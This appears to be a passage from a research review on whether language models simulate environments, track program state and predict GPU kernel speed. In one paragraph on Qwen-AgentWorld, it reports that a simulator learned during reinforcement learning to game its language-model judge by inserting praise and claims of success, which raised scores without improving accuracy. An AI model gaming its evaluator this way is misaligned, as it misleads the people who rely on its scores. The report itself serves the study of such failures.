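Fine-tuned models needed less data to learn the simpler environments. In ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld, accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 episodes, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well as one with 7 billion. On WebShop, accuracy kept improving up to about 70,000 episodes, and larger models did better. Accuracy on StableToolBench was still rising at 160,000 examples.

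Li, Wang and colleagues also tested the ALFWorld model on new layouts and new types of room. Agents' success rates inside the model stayed close to their rates in ALFWorld itself, so the model hadn't just memorised the training rooms. But it had a list of each new room's contents, so it had the easier task of applying familiar household rules to different objects.

Training on several environments together, with 1,000 episodes from each, gave better predictions than training on 1,000 episodes from one environment. Predictions improved most in TextWorld and WebShop but got worse in StableToolBench. The researchers suggest that the model reused rules common to several environments. It may also have become better at writing in the terse style of a game or website.

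The simulator was trained on episodes produced by GPT-4o, and it worked less well for agents that behaved differently. In a further test on SciWorld, the researchers replaced 4,000 of these episodes with 1,000 from each of four other agents. The consistency ratio for GPT-4o mini, which supplied none of the new episodes, rose from 0.49 to 0.81. The average ratio for the four unfamiliar agents rose from 0.83 to 0.91.

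However, the success rate of the four agents' replayed actions hardly changed, rising from 33.3% to 33.7%. Most of the increase in the average ratio came from GPT-4o mini, which completes so few tasks in the real SciWorld (12.6%) that an improvement of four percentage points greatly changes its ratio. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose episodes were in the new mixture, the ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.75. Varied training data may well make a simulator more robust, as it did for the networks trained on taxi routes, but this experiment only weakly supports the idea.

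### Phones, terminals and web pages

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, extends next-state prediction to seven kinds of computer environment: software tools, web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. For the last three, the model reads and writes a text description of the screen. The team trained two models on more than 10 million recorded interactions, taught them to reason about the outcome before writing a reply, and then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate predictions. Some of the terminal and programming tasks require the model to work out what a program will do, a problem that other researchers study separately.

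A simulator can't predict some terminal output exactly, such as the identification number of a new process. The team's benchmark therefore requires an exact match only for computed results and the contents of files the agent has read. Details that were already in the environment, such as the version of an installed program, only have to be plausible, and process numbers and times only have to be in the right format and range. Another language model, GPT-5.2, compares each prediction with the real reply and scores it for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality.

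The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.71 out of 100, compared with 54.74 for the same model without this training and 58.25 for GPT-5.4. The team says its model "significantly outperforms" the leading general models, but a lead of less than half a point over GPT-5.4 doesn't support that. Web search was the hardest domain for every model, with a best score of 37.82, because it depends most on facts that the history doesn't contain.

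A simulator can also learn to exploit a language model used as its judge. During reinforcement learning, the simulator learned to add praise to its predictions, such as a statement that an operation had succeeded with every field correct, which raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. The team reduced the problem by adding automatic checks and giving the judge stricter instructions.

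*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) proposes judging a prediction by its effect on the agent. A simulator is perfect by this standard if the agent would choose each possible action with the same probability after the predicted reply as after the real one. Differences in wording matter only if they change what the agent does. However, the result depends on the agent, because any simulator would look perfect when tested with an agent that ignored the replies.

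Trace2Env, a system by Long and colleagues, simulates an environment without changing the language model's weights. It first turns recorded interactions into a reference on the environment's commands and apparent rules, with examples of real replies. During a simulation, a language model uses this reference to propose a reply and a list of changes to the state. A separate program checks and records the changes, so a deleted file stays deleted.

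With Trace2Env, the consistency ratio rose from 0.032 to 0.914 on ALFWorld and from 0.53 to 0.71 on SciWorld. The simulated success rate on ALFWorld fell from 97% to 88%, partly because the simulator now rejected commands that the real game would reject. Trace2Env also scored 65.4 on the terminal part of the Qwen benchmark and 59.6 on the web part, compared with 57.7 and 51.0 for Qwen-AgentWorld. Its web score benefited from recordings of the same four websites used in the test.

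These results are limited evidence about implicit world models, because Trace2Env keeps the state in an explicit record outside the network. The language model still has to work out what each action changes, but it doesn't have to remember the result. In tests on terminals, recorded examples also improved predictions more than the general rules the system had extracted from them. Without the examples, the rules didn't help at all.

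### A search engine made from memory

Training an agent to answer questions with a search engine takes many searches, which can be expensive. In *SSRL* (Self-Search Reinforcement Learning), Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the language model provide the search results itself. Given a question, the model writes some reasoning, a search query, the information a search engine might return, and then either another query or an answer. It writes all of this as one continuous text, with no access to the web.

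Training adjusts the model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(y | x) ‖ π₀(y | x))

where x is the question, y is everything the model writes, and r is the reward. π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed reference model. The KL term measures how far their probabilities have moved apart, and β sets the penalty for this. With a real search engine, the model's text would also depend on results from outside. Here the results are part of y.

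A correct answer gets a reward of 1 if it is in the required format and 0.9 if it isn't. A wrong answer gets 0.1 in the required format and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on whether the search results the model invents are true. Fan and colleagues also excluded those results from the training loss, which improved performance. The method therefore mainly teaches the model to ask itself useful questions and use what it recalls, rather than directly training it to imitate a search engine more accurately.

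On six sets of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 43.1% after this training, compared with 38.6% after similar training without the search format. The best competing method, which trained with a separate language model as the search engine and used Google in the test, averaged 41.5%. The lead over that method comes entirely from one set, Bamboogle, where the scores were 54.4% and 40.3%. On the other five, the model trained to do without a search engine averaged slightly less than the competing method (40.9% against 41.8%), which is still an impressive result without search.

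Fan and colleagues then replaced the invented results with real ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose from 30.2% to 47.9% with up to three real searches, and two smaller models also improved. The skill of searching therefore transferred from the simulation to the real web. The size of the improvement suggests how much information the simulated search engine had lacked. The average for Llama-3.1-8B fell instead, to between 35.5% and 41.6%, depending on the number of real searches.

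SSRL simulates a search engine, and searching doesn't change the web. The model needs to know what web pages are likely to contain, but it doesn't need to model change, so it needs what Andreas calls a map rather than an orrery. *From Word to World* tests how states change, but in kitchens, shops and simplified laboratories. SciWorld has stoves and thermometers, but the study doesn't report how accurately the models predict temperatures. Neither work tests quantitative physics or the behaviour of chips. Barnes describes internal simulations of hardware as a research direction, and these would need their own tests, which would use measured times instead of written replies.

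### Does a simulator help the agent?

An imperfect simulator can still be useful. A WebShop episode ends when the agent buys something, so Li, Wang and colleagues had their model simulate the purchase first, and the agent went ahead only if the model predicted success. With up to two checks per episode, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%. Most other agents improved by only one to six percentage points, and with 200 test tasks, some of those gains could be chance. More checks didn't always help. With up to 50, GPT-4-turbo's success rate was 25.6%. The model had also learned to predict whether a purchase would satisfy the customer's request, so it was evaluating products as much as simulating the website.

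Simulated episodes can also serve as training data. In SciWorld, an agent trained on 1,000 successful simulated episodes did as well as one trained on 1,000 real ones. The Qwen Team trained an agent on 4,000 simulated environments of a kind absent from its simulator's training. The agent's scores on two benchmarks rose from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so the quality of the simulation mattered.

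For search agents, the Qwen Team used a fictional world with invented facts. This is the reverse of SSRL, because the agent can't answer from memory and has to learn to search. Agents trained in controlled simulations of this kind scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for agents trained with a live search engine.

In these experiments, the researchers decided how to use the simulator. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, left that decision to the agents. They tested nine models that accept images on four kinds of task, including navigating a room and pushing boxes. The models could choose to try out actions in the simulator before taking them. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

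| Agent | Used the simulator at least once | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Most of the agents did worse with the simulator available, and worse still when the researchers required them to use it. They often planned repeatedly without acting. Agents that consulted the simulator more often succeeded less often, though difficult tasks probably cause both.

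The agents' results may be partly due to the test's design. In the published procedure, a simulated action uses up one of a limited number of turns, just as a real action does, so an agent that checked every action could run out of turns. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may use a simulator better. Still, the study shows that a correct prediction doesn't help an agent that can't act on it. Lepori and colleagues similarly found that language models represented the layout of a grid internally but couldn't use it.

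### Working out unfamiliar rules

Kitchens, shops and terminals are common in training text, but *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether an agent can learn the rules of a world it has never seen. Each environment is a small game on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The agent can press a few keys or select a cell, but nobody tells it what these actions do or how to win. It has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan.

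The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a person who represents typical good performance completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the agent's score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that needs 20 actions where the person needs 10 therefore gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels, which combine several rules, count for more. This scoring makes trying actions at random a poor strategy. The designers kept only environments that at least two of ten human testers had solved completely on their first attempt.

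When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a special test setup.

The setup, or harness, is the software that passes observations to the model and determines what it can remember between turns. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. The title overstates the harness's role, since even the lower score is far above any from March, although the March tests used a plainer harness. Memory still clearly matters. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two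 settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history.

These scores are strong evidence that current models can infer unfamiliar rules from a few observations, because an agent can't match human efficiency without predicting roughly what its actions will do. But the rules may be in the model's written notes and reasoning rather than in a representation it maintains internally. The games also use discrete moves on a grid, with some intuitive physics such as bouncing but no measured quantities. A low score doesn't show that a model failed to learn the rules, because exploration, planning and memory also affect the score. Asking the model to predict the next screen after an action it hasn't tried would test separately whether it learned them.

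## Can language models follow the state of a running program?

The state of a running program is easier to check than that of most physical systems or simulated games. The Python interpreter, which runs Python code, can record the variables and where execution has reached after every line, so researchers can compare a language model's account of a run with the true one, value by value.

### One loop, line by line

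Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, uses this short function as an example:

```
def f(a, b):
    y = a
    for i in range(b):
        y += y * i
    return y
```

The loop runs b times, with i counting up from 0, and each pass adds y × i to y. The table traces f(1, 3). The last column shows what happens if someone writes 2 instead of 1 after the first pass and makes no other mistakes.

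| Line just run | i | y | y after one early mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = a | – | 1 | 1 |
| for, first pass | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y += y * i | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| for, second pass | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| y += y * i | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| for, third pass | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| y += y * i | 2 | 6 | 12 |

Each pass multiplies y by i + 1, so the mistake doubles the final answer. If the line inside the loop were y = 4 * i instead, each pass would overwrite the old value, and the mistake would disappear on the next pass.

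The loop multiplies a by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to b, so a model could also get 6 from the formula f(a, b) = a × b! without going through the loop. As with the spring, a correct final value doesn't show that the model followed the state.

### A robot on a grid

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) looked for program state in a model's activations. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs for a robot on an eight-by-eight grid. Each program was a list of 6 to 10 commands, such as moving forward, turning left or putting down a marker. Before each program, the training text gave five starting grids and the grids the program turned them into, but never the grids in between.

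After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids. Jin and Rinard recorded its activations as it wrote, averaged them over the layers, and trained probes to recover the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each command. Combined accuracy was 63% for a linear probe and 82% for a small two-layer network.

The probes might have calculated the robot's state themselves from a record of the starting grids and the commands so far. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands. One version swapped left and right, and another changed all five commands, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward. They reran the programs under the new rules and trained new probes to predict the new states from the original activations. If the activations held only a record of the starting grids and commands, the new probes should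 have done as well as the old ones.

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse, so the activations contain something specific to the real meanings. But for the two-layer network, the drop was only 1.7 points when left and right were swapped, which is hard to interpret because a probe could get most of the mirrored path by reflecting the real one. The harsher version gives a bigger drop but is a less fair comparison, because four of its five commands turn the robot, compared with two under the real meanings. This makes the robot's direction harder to work out from any list of commands.

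What Jin and Rinard call an intervention changes the probe's task but not the model's activations, so it doesn't test whether the model uses the robot's position to choose the next command. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) later used linear probes on language models working as coding agents and found representations of programs there too.

### Training on execution traces

*CWM* (2025) describes Meta's Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters whose training text includes the intermediate states of running programs. To produce this text, Meta's researchers ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded their execution traces. Each trace begins with the source code and then alternates between the local variables and the line about to run, with an ellipsis for any value that hasn't changed. At each step, the model has to predict which line runs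 next and what the variables are afterwards. In the loop above, when y and i are both 2 and the next line is y += y * i, it should predict that y becomes 6.

The main test was CruxEval, in which a model predicts the outputs of 800 short Python functions. Code World Model was right 67% of the time when it had to answer immediately. Writing out the full trace first raised this to 88%. Reasoning in ordinary language raised it to 94%, but the reasoning was more than twice as long as the trace. About 97% of the individual states in the model's traces were exactly right.

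CruxEval tests whether a model can predict what short functions do. For smaller models, with 8 billion parameters each, adding the traces to the training data raised accuracy on this test from 44.6% to 73.9%. Their score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, barely changed, at 18.6% without traces and 18.4% with them. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) reports more benefit for contest problems that fit in a single file, but notes that the main weakness of simulated execution is demanding calculations, such as multiplying large numbers.

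Full traces become very long. Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, trained models to skip ahead, as programmers do when they tell a debugger to run to a particular line. The model must predict the variables at that line without writing out the states in between. Their 32-billion-parameter model predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for the main debugger commands.

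### Where the traces go wrong

Rahmani examined Code World Model's mistakes. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises that Rahmani turned into questions about what a program outputs, the model got 91.4% right. Nearly half of the failures were traces that ran past the 8,000-token limit before finishing.

Strings, the data type for text, made up 46% of the outputs on CruxEval but 73% of the wrong answers. To separate the effect of strings from that of complicated code, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another, so that each worked on the result of the last. With seven other kinds of data, such as numbers and lists, the model got all 70 chains of five functions right. With strings, its accuracy fell from 75% for chains of two functions to 58% for three, 39% for four and 25% for five.

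The model averaged 95.3% accuracy on single string functions. If mistakes were independent, it would get about 79% of five-function chains right. Its actual score was much lower, so chaining made the individual steps harder. Rahmani attributes this to the way the same characters can form different tokens depending on their neighbours. The separator "-." is one token when it stands alone, but that token doesn't occur in "a-.-.b", and the model failed to split the string there. This explanation is plausible, but Rahmani didn't test it on a model that reads single characters. Some of the functions also lengthen the string, which gives the model more characters to get wrong. Rewriting the programs so that their traces showed more of the intermediate values helped little, raising the score for five-function chains to 28%.

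Rahmani took another test from *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026). It uses long programs in which each line reshuffles the values of five variables, such as a, b, c, d, e = b, a, e, c, d. Code World Model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, usually because it wrote a next line that didn't match the program, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model was still 90% accurate after 128 lines. A reshuffle never erases an earlier mistake, so this implies fewer than one mistake per thousand updates.

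Copying the next line is harder than it looks, because the lines are all similar and the model has to keep its place among them. That place is the part of the program's state that the model lost. The taxi model that Beckmann and colleagues examined failed in a similar way, by mistaking its position on an accurate map.

### Written state and internal state

With a full trace, the model never has to hold the program's state for long, because the latest values are already in the text and each new state requires only one update. If the model has to answer immediately, it must compute every update in its activations before it writes the first token.

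The Othello network had too few layers to make 60 updates one after another, and a long program poses the same problem. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that when a model writes the state as text, the state returns to the bottom layer, where the next update can begin.

A network can follow some programs using far fewer layers than the program has lines. For example, if eight lines each reshuffle five variables, the network can merge lines 1 and 2 into a single reshuffle and, at the same time, merge 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. It can then merge the four results into two, and the two into one. This takes three rounds instead of eight, and 128 lines take only seven. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the program's length is enough.

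A trained transformer has a fixed number of layers, though. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that no such transformer can track variables through programs of every length in the hardest cases, if two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, while NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Researchers widely believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) reports that, on the same assumption, a transformer that writes out intermediate steps can solve problems beyond TC⁰.

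The difficulty also depends on what each line does. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of update. The researchers trained small transformers on programs with 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on programs with up to 64,000. They also tested four leading models without special training: Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

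| Kind of update | Example | Small transformers trained on the task | Leading models on long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | x = 4 | Learned it, but failed on much longer programs | Strong |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | Learned it, but failed on much longer programs | Strong |
| Change the old value | x = x + 5 | Learned it, but failed on much longer programs | Fell to chance |
| Swap | x, y = y, x | Did not fully learn it | Fell to chance |

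The leading models' accuracy fell to chance on the last two kinds when inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. An early mistake carries through to the end in both these kinds of update, as it does in the loop in the first table, whereas overwriting removes it. The results don't show whether the models miscalculated the values or lost their place among thousands of similar lines, as Code World Model did.

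Small recurrent networks, which update a running summary after every token, did much better, handling the first three kinds of update at every length tested. This suggests that the transformers' difficulty comes partly from their design, not only from the training data.

A model can still do some of the work of running a program in its activations. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, studied short Python programs whose answer is a single digit. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a linear probe could recover the answer from the activations an average of 10.7 layers before the model's remaining layers could produce it from them. To test the remaining layers, the researchers moved the activations at the last token into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, and let the rest of the network run. This test probably overstates the delay, because in an ordinary run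 the later layers can still use the code.

Chen and colleagues also compared loops with the same computation written out line by line. The answer became decodable at about the same layer in both, but the two versions differed in whether and when the later layers could use it.

A model can fail at even a simple lookup after it has represented the answer. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models prompts that paired names with words, much as a program pairs variables with values, and then asked for the word that went with one name. The fully trained Pythia-1.4B was right 32% of the time. Pushing its activations towards the answer a probe had decoded raised this to 75%. The probe could therefore often decode the correct pairing when the model answered wrongly, although they caution that the unmodified model may not use the direction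 they changed.

### Current models without an interpreter

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested several recent models on 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly contest solutions. The models couldn't run any code. Each program had one input that made it finish quickly and another that made it run longer. In one program, a loop ran 5 times with the first input and 1,002 with the second. The models had to predict the final output for both inputs. For the longer run, they also had to predict the values of selected variables partway through a loop and just after it. The table shows the percentage they got right.

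| Model and setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Variables inside loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Reasoning made the largest difference, as the theory about layers suggests. Without it, DeepSeek's model almost never got the variables right. Reasoning can also help in other ways, for example by letting a model recognise an algorithm and find a formula for the result.

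The gap between predicting outputs and predicting variables could exist because the models reached some outputs by shortcuts that skip the intermediate state. But questions about variables are also harder, because a correct answer usually requires several values, all of which have to be right.

Other results from the study also fit the idea that the models use shortcuts. If the models stepped through every line, longer runs should give them more chances to make a mistake. Among Python programs, after controlling for the type of question and the amount of data in memory, doubling the length of the run raised the odds of an error by only about 5%, and the estimate was consistent with no effect. The models did make more mistakes when the same program was given its longer input. In 2,397 comparisons, 528 answers went from right to wrong and 147 from wrong to right. However, the longer inputs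 also changed the numbers involved and the path through the code, so the length of the run may not be the cause.

### What a trace leaves out

Code World Model's traces record only local variables, not global variables or side effects such as files the program writes. Adding these would give a fuller account of what the program computes, but the traces would still leave out the hardware.

If a program adds up the same list of numbers twice, the trace shows the same values both times, but on a real chip the second pass may be faster because the first left the list in the cache. A model could therefore predict every variable correctly without predicting how many milliseconds the program takes or any of its cache misses, when the chip has to fetch data from slower memory. The number of lines in the trace roughly indicates the amount of work, but the time each line takes depends on the chip and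 on what is already in its cache.

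## Can language models predict how fast code runs on a given chip?

A GPU kernel's running time depends on how much arithmetic it does, how much data it moves to and from memory, how much of that data the caches can supply, and how evenly the chip divides the work.

### What sets a kernel's running time

A GPU contains many processors that work in parallel. The A100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip from 2020, has 108. Yao, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *KernelSight-LM* that each processor has its own arithmetic units and small cache. All the processors share a larger cache and the main memory, which holds far more data but is slower.

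The roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009, gives a minimum running time:

time ≥ max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

The formula takes the larger of the two times, not their sum, because a chip can do arithmetic on some data while it fetches more.

The first section's kernel, which adds two lists, moves 12 bytes per addition. With 2²⁸ (about 268 million) four-byte numbers in each list, it moves 3.2 gigabytes, which takes 1.6 milliseconds at 2 terabytes per second. Its 2²⁸ additions take 0.013 milliseconds at 20 trillion operations per second. (Both rates are close to the A100's.) The kernel therefore needs at least 1.6 milliseconds. As before, doubling the memory bandwidth would halve this minimum, and faster arithmetic would not change it.

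The kernel's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte, is 1/12, or about 0.08. The two times in the formula are equal at 10 operations per byte, which is the chip's balance point. A kernel with a lower intensity is memory-bound, meaning memory sets the minimum time, and one with a higher intensity is compute-bound.

The same kernel can be memory-bound on one chip and compute-bound on another. *PIPEWEAVE* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares NVIDIA's H20 and H800. The H20 has about 15% of the H800's peak arithmetic rate but 120% of its memory bandwidth, so its balance point is about an eighth as high.

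Caches make it hard to know in advance how many bytes a program will move. Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating GPU Roofline Arithmetic Intensity with Off-the-Shelf LLMs and Compiler Artifacts*, measured a particle simulation called lavaMD. The same code moved 290 megabytes on an A10 but only about 150 on an A100 or H100, which have larger caches.

Scheduling can also make a kernel take longer than its minimum time. A GPU divides a kernel into blocks of work and assigns them to its processors. In Yao and colleagues' example, a chip with four processors receives nine equal blocks. The chip needs three rounds, and three processors are idle in the last one. The kernel takes a third longer than it would if the work divided evenly.

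### Compute-bound or memory-bound?

The simplest question for a language model is which of the two limits applies. *Can Large Language Models Predict Parallel Code Performance?* (Bolet, Hasabnis and colleagues, 2025) first checked whether language models know the roofline model. Given a chip's peak rates and a program's arithmetic intensity, the language models chose the right limit at least 90% of the time, and the reasoning models always did.

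The researchers then replaced the intensity with the source code of 340 programs. Half were compute-bound and half memory-bound on an NVIDIA RTX 3080. The best models, o1 and o3-mini-high, were right 64% of the time. GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. So the models could apply the formula but had trouble working out the numbers that go into it.

Even the 64% may not come from estimating intensity. Most of the single-precision and integer work the researchers measured was memory-bound on this chip, so a rule such as "programs that use double-precision numbers are compute-bound" might also have beaten guessing. Because the researchers used only one chip, a model that ignored the chip's specifications could have scored just as well.

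The prompt also mislabeled a loop that adds one array to another as compute-bound, when it is memory-bound for the same reason as the kernel above. This probably didn't matter much, because the best score was still 64% with real programs as examples. Fine-tuning didn't help either. After training on 272 of the programs, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer for all the others.

In 2026, Bolet and colleagues tested three newer models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers ran five programs on four chips, varying the code and settings to get 179 cases. The models estimated the number of operations and bytes, and the researchers worked out the limit from those estimates. From source code, the models got the limit right in 65–80% of attempts. When the prompt also included the compiled instructions, which the chip executes, they were right in 78–92%.

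A coin flip is too weak a baseline for these scores. A rule that ignores the code and picks the more common answer for each combination of chip and number format is right 73.2% of the time. That figure overstates the rule's accuracy because the researchers fitted and scored it on the same cases. Even so, only GPT-5.6 Sol beat it from source code alone, but all three models beat it when given the compiled instructions.

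Many cases were also easy. In 109 of them, the intensity was more than a factor of four from the chip's balance point, so a rough estimate was enough. GPT-5.6 Sol was right over 95% of the time in these cases. In the 40 cases within a factor of two, it was right 42.5% of the time from source code and 79.5% with the compiled instructions.

### Counting operations and bytes

The models' numerical estimates were much less accurate than their choice of limit. Even when the models had the compiled instructions, only 26–32% of estimated intensities were within a factor of 1.2 of the measured value. Estimated operation counts were within that factor 59–88% of the time, but estimated memory traffic was only 36–40% of the time.

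A model can mostly work out the number of operations from the program by multiplying the operations in each loop by the number of repetitions and threads. In a poster with the same title as the 2025 study, Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues listed estimates for five kernels, all within 5% of the measured counts. *Counting Without Running* (2025) made this kind of counting a separate test. Memory traffic is harder to estimate because it also depends on what is in the caches at each moment.

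The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates of memory traffic were within a factor of 1.2, when it had the compiled instructions.

| Program | A10 | A100 | H100 | AMD MI300X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inversek2j | 35% | 50% | 52% | 98% |
| lavaMD | 5% | 92% | 100% | 8% |
| particlefilter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| particles | 92% | 52% | 55% | 5% |
| srad | 0% | 70% | 82% | 5% |

For lavaMD, the model's typical estimate of memory traffic was about 140 megabytes on the A100 and H100, close to the true 150. On the A10, it was about 195, well below the true 290. The prompt included the A10's specifications, and the model correctly predicted more traffic on that chip, but not enough. The A10's smaller cache may explain the larger error. If a cache is large enough, each piece of data comes from memory only once, so adding up the sizes of the arrays gives a good estimate. With a smaller cache,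 the estimate also depends on which data the chip discards and fetches again.

In the program particlefilter, neighbouring threads access locations 276 bytes apart in a temporary array. A GPU fetches memory in fixed-size chunks, so much of what it fetches may go unused. The model's typical estimates for the original versions of the program were too low by a factor of 4 to 26.

The programs came from public benchmarks, so the models might have recognised them. To test this, Bolet and colleagues removed the comments and gave every function and variable a neutral name. These changes had no consistent effect on accuracy, so the models probably didn't depend on familiar names. They could still have recognised an algorithm by its structure, and five programs are too few to show how accurate the estimates would be for new kinds of kernel.

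The researchers also tested the models in a sandbox where they could compile and run their own analysis code, but not run the kernel on a GPU. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's intensity estimates within a factor of 1.2 rose from 32.4% to 38.9%, at 3.6 times the cost. The other two models did not clearly improve. In some of its attempts at lavaMD, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a small simulator of the chip's cache, so the simulator, not the model, tracked the cache's contents.

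### Learning from a million measurements

In *Omniwise*, Wang, Awad and colleagues (2025) collected about 955,000 kernels for AMD GPUs, with readings from the chips' performance counters. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 90% of the kernels to predict these readings, which included memory bandwidth and cache hit rates (the share of requests served from a cache). On test kernels, more than 90% of the model's predictions were within 10% of the measured value, including 94% of those for cache hit rates.

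These results look much better than the general-purpose models' estimates of memory traffic, but the test was easier. Wang and colleagues enlarged their dataset by compiling the same kernel with different settings, running it on two chips, and replacing its variable names with random ones. They took about 4,000 test kernels from the same pool. They report no overlap with the training set, but don't say whether they put all versions of a kernel in the same set. If they didn't, the model may have trained on near copies of the test kernels.

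Many of the kernels were also alike to begin with. Some came from a program that generates short random kernels, and others from GPT-4o's solutions to standard problems. All used large inputs. Copying the readings of the most similar training kernel would have been a useful baseline, but Wang and colleagues don't report it.

The best scores, for arithmetic intensity, are the least informative. For main memory, 98.2% of predictions were within 2% of the measured value, and the same share were within 10%. The two shares probably match because of rounding. The researchers divided each intensity by 2,048 and kept three decimal places, so any intensity below about one operation per byte became 0.000. Vector addition, at 0.08, would have the same label as a kernel with ten times its intensity. With so few possible labels, a prediction tends to be either exactly right or far off.

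Both AMD chips were in the training data, so the results don't show whether the model could predict readings for a third.

### Which version is faster?

A programmer choosing between two versions of a program only needs to know which is faster. In *Learning Reasoning World Models for Parallel Code*, Singh, Guha and colleagues (2026) trained models to make a related comparison between programs that use OpenMP, a system for dividing work among parallel threads. The models had to predict which of two programs would spend a larger share of its threads' time on useful work rather than on waiting and coordination. In one example, this share was 96% with 4 threads and 44% with 64.

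The researchers tested the models on programs for problems from a separate benchmark. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 49.3% to 58.6% on programs by GPT-4.1 mini, and from 46.5% to 54.8% on programs by GPT-5.1. Accuracy was lower when the two programs had similar shares. These are small gains over guessing, and the measure isn't speed, since a program that kept every thread busy with unnecessary arithmetic would score well on it.

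Singh and colleagues describe their models as reasoning through what happens when the code runs. However, they trained the models on reasoning that another language model wrote after it was given the measurements. That language model was instructed to reason forward from the code, but it could still have written a plausible explanation to fit the measurements. The study did not test whether the predictions carry over to a different processor.

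*GPU Forecasters* asks a model to predict a kernel's speed relative to a reference kernel, because the researchers consider it intractable to predict a time in seconds from source code. The model assigns a probability to each of eight ranges, from much slower than the reference to more than four times as fast. The test set contained 480 kernels for six tasks, and the researchers had timed each kernel on an A100.

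Forecasts are useful because measuring a kernel's speed is slow. Compiling, checking and timing a kernel took an average of 20 seconds in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming, and two and a half minutes in CUDA. A GPU has to time kernels one by one, because other work would disturb the measurement. A forecast took 15 seconds, but one GPU could run many forecasts at once.

The researchers ranked the kernels by predicted speed and calculated how fast the best kernel would be if someone measured only the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, then averaged the five results. By this measure, Gemini 3 Flash recovered 93% of the best available speedup and GPT-OSS-20B recovered 83%. The larger shares make a high score easy to reach. If the 80 kernels for a task are spread evenly over the eight speed ranges, a random quarter of them will include one from the fastest range about 95% of the time.

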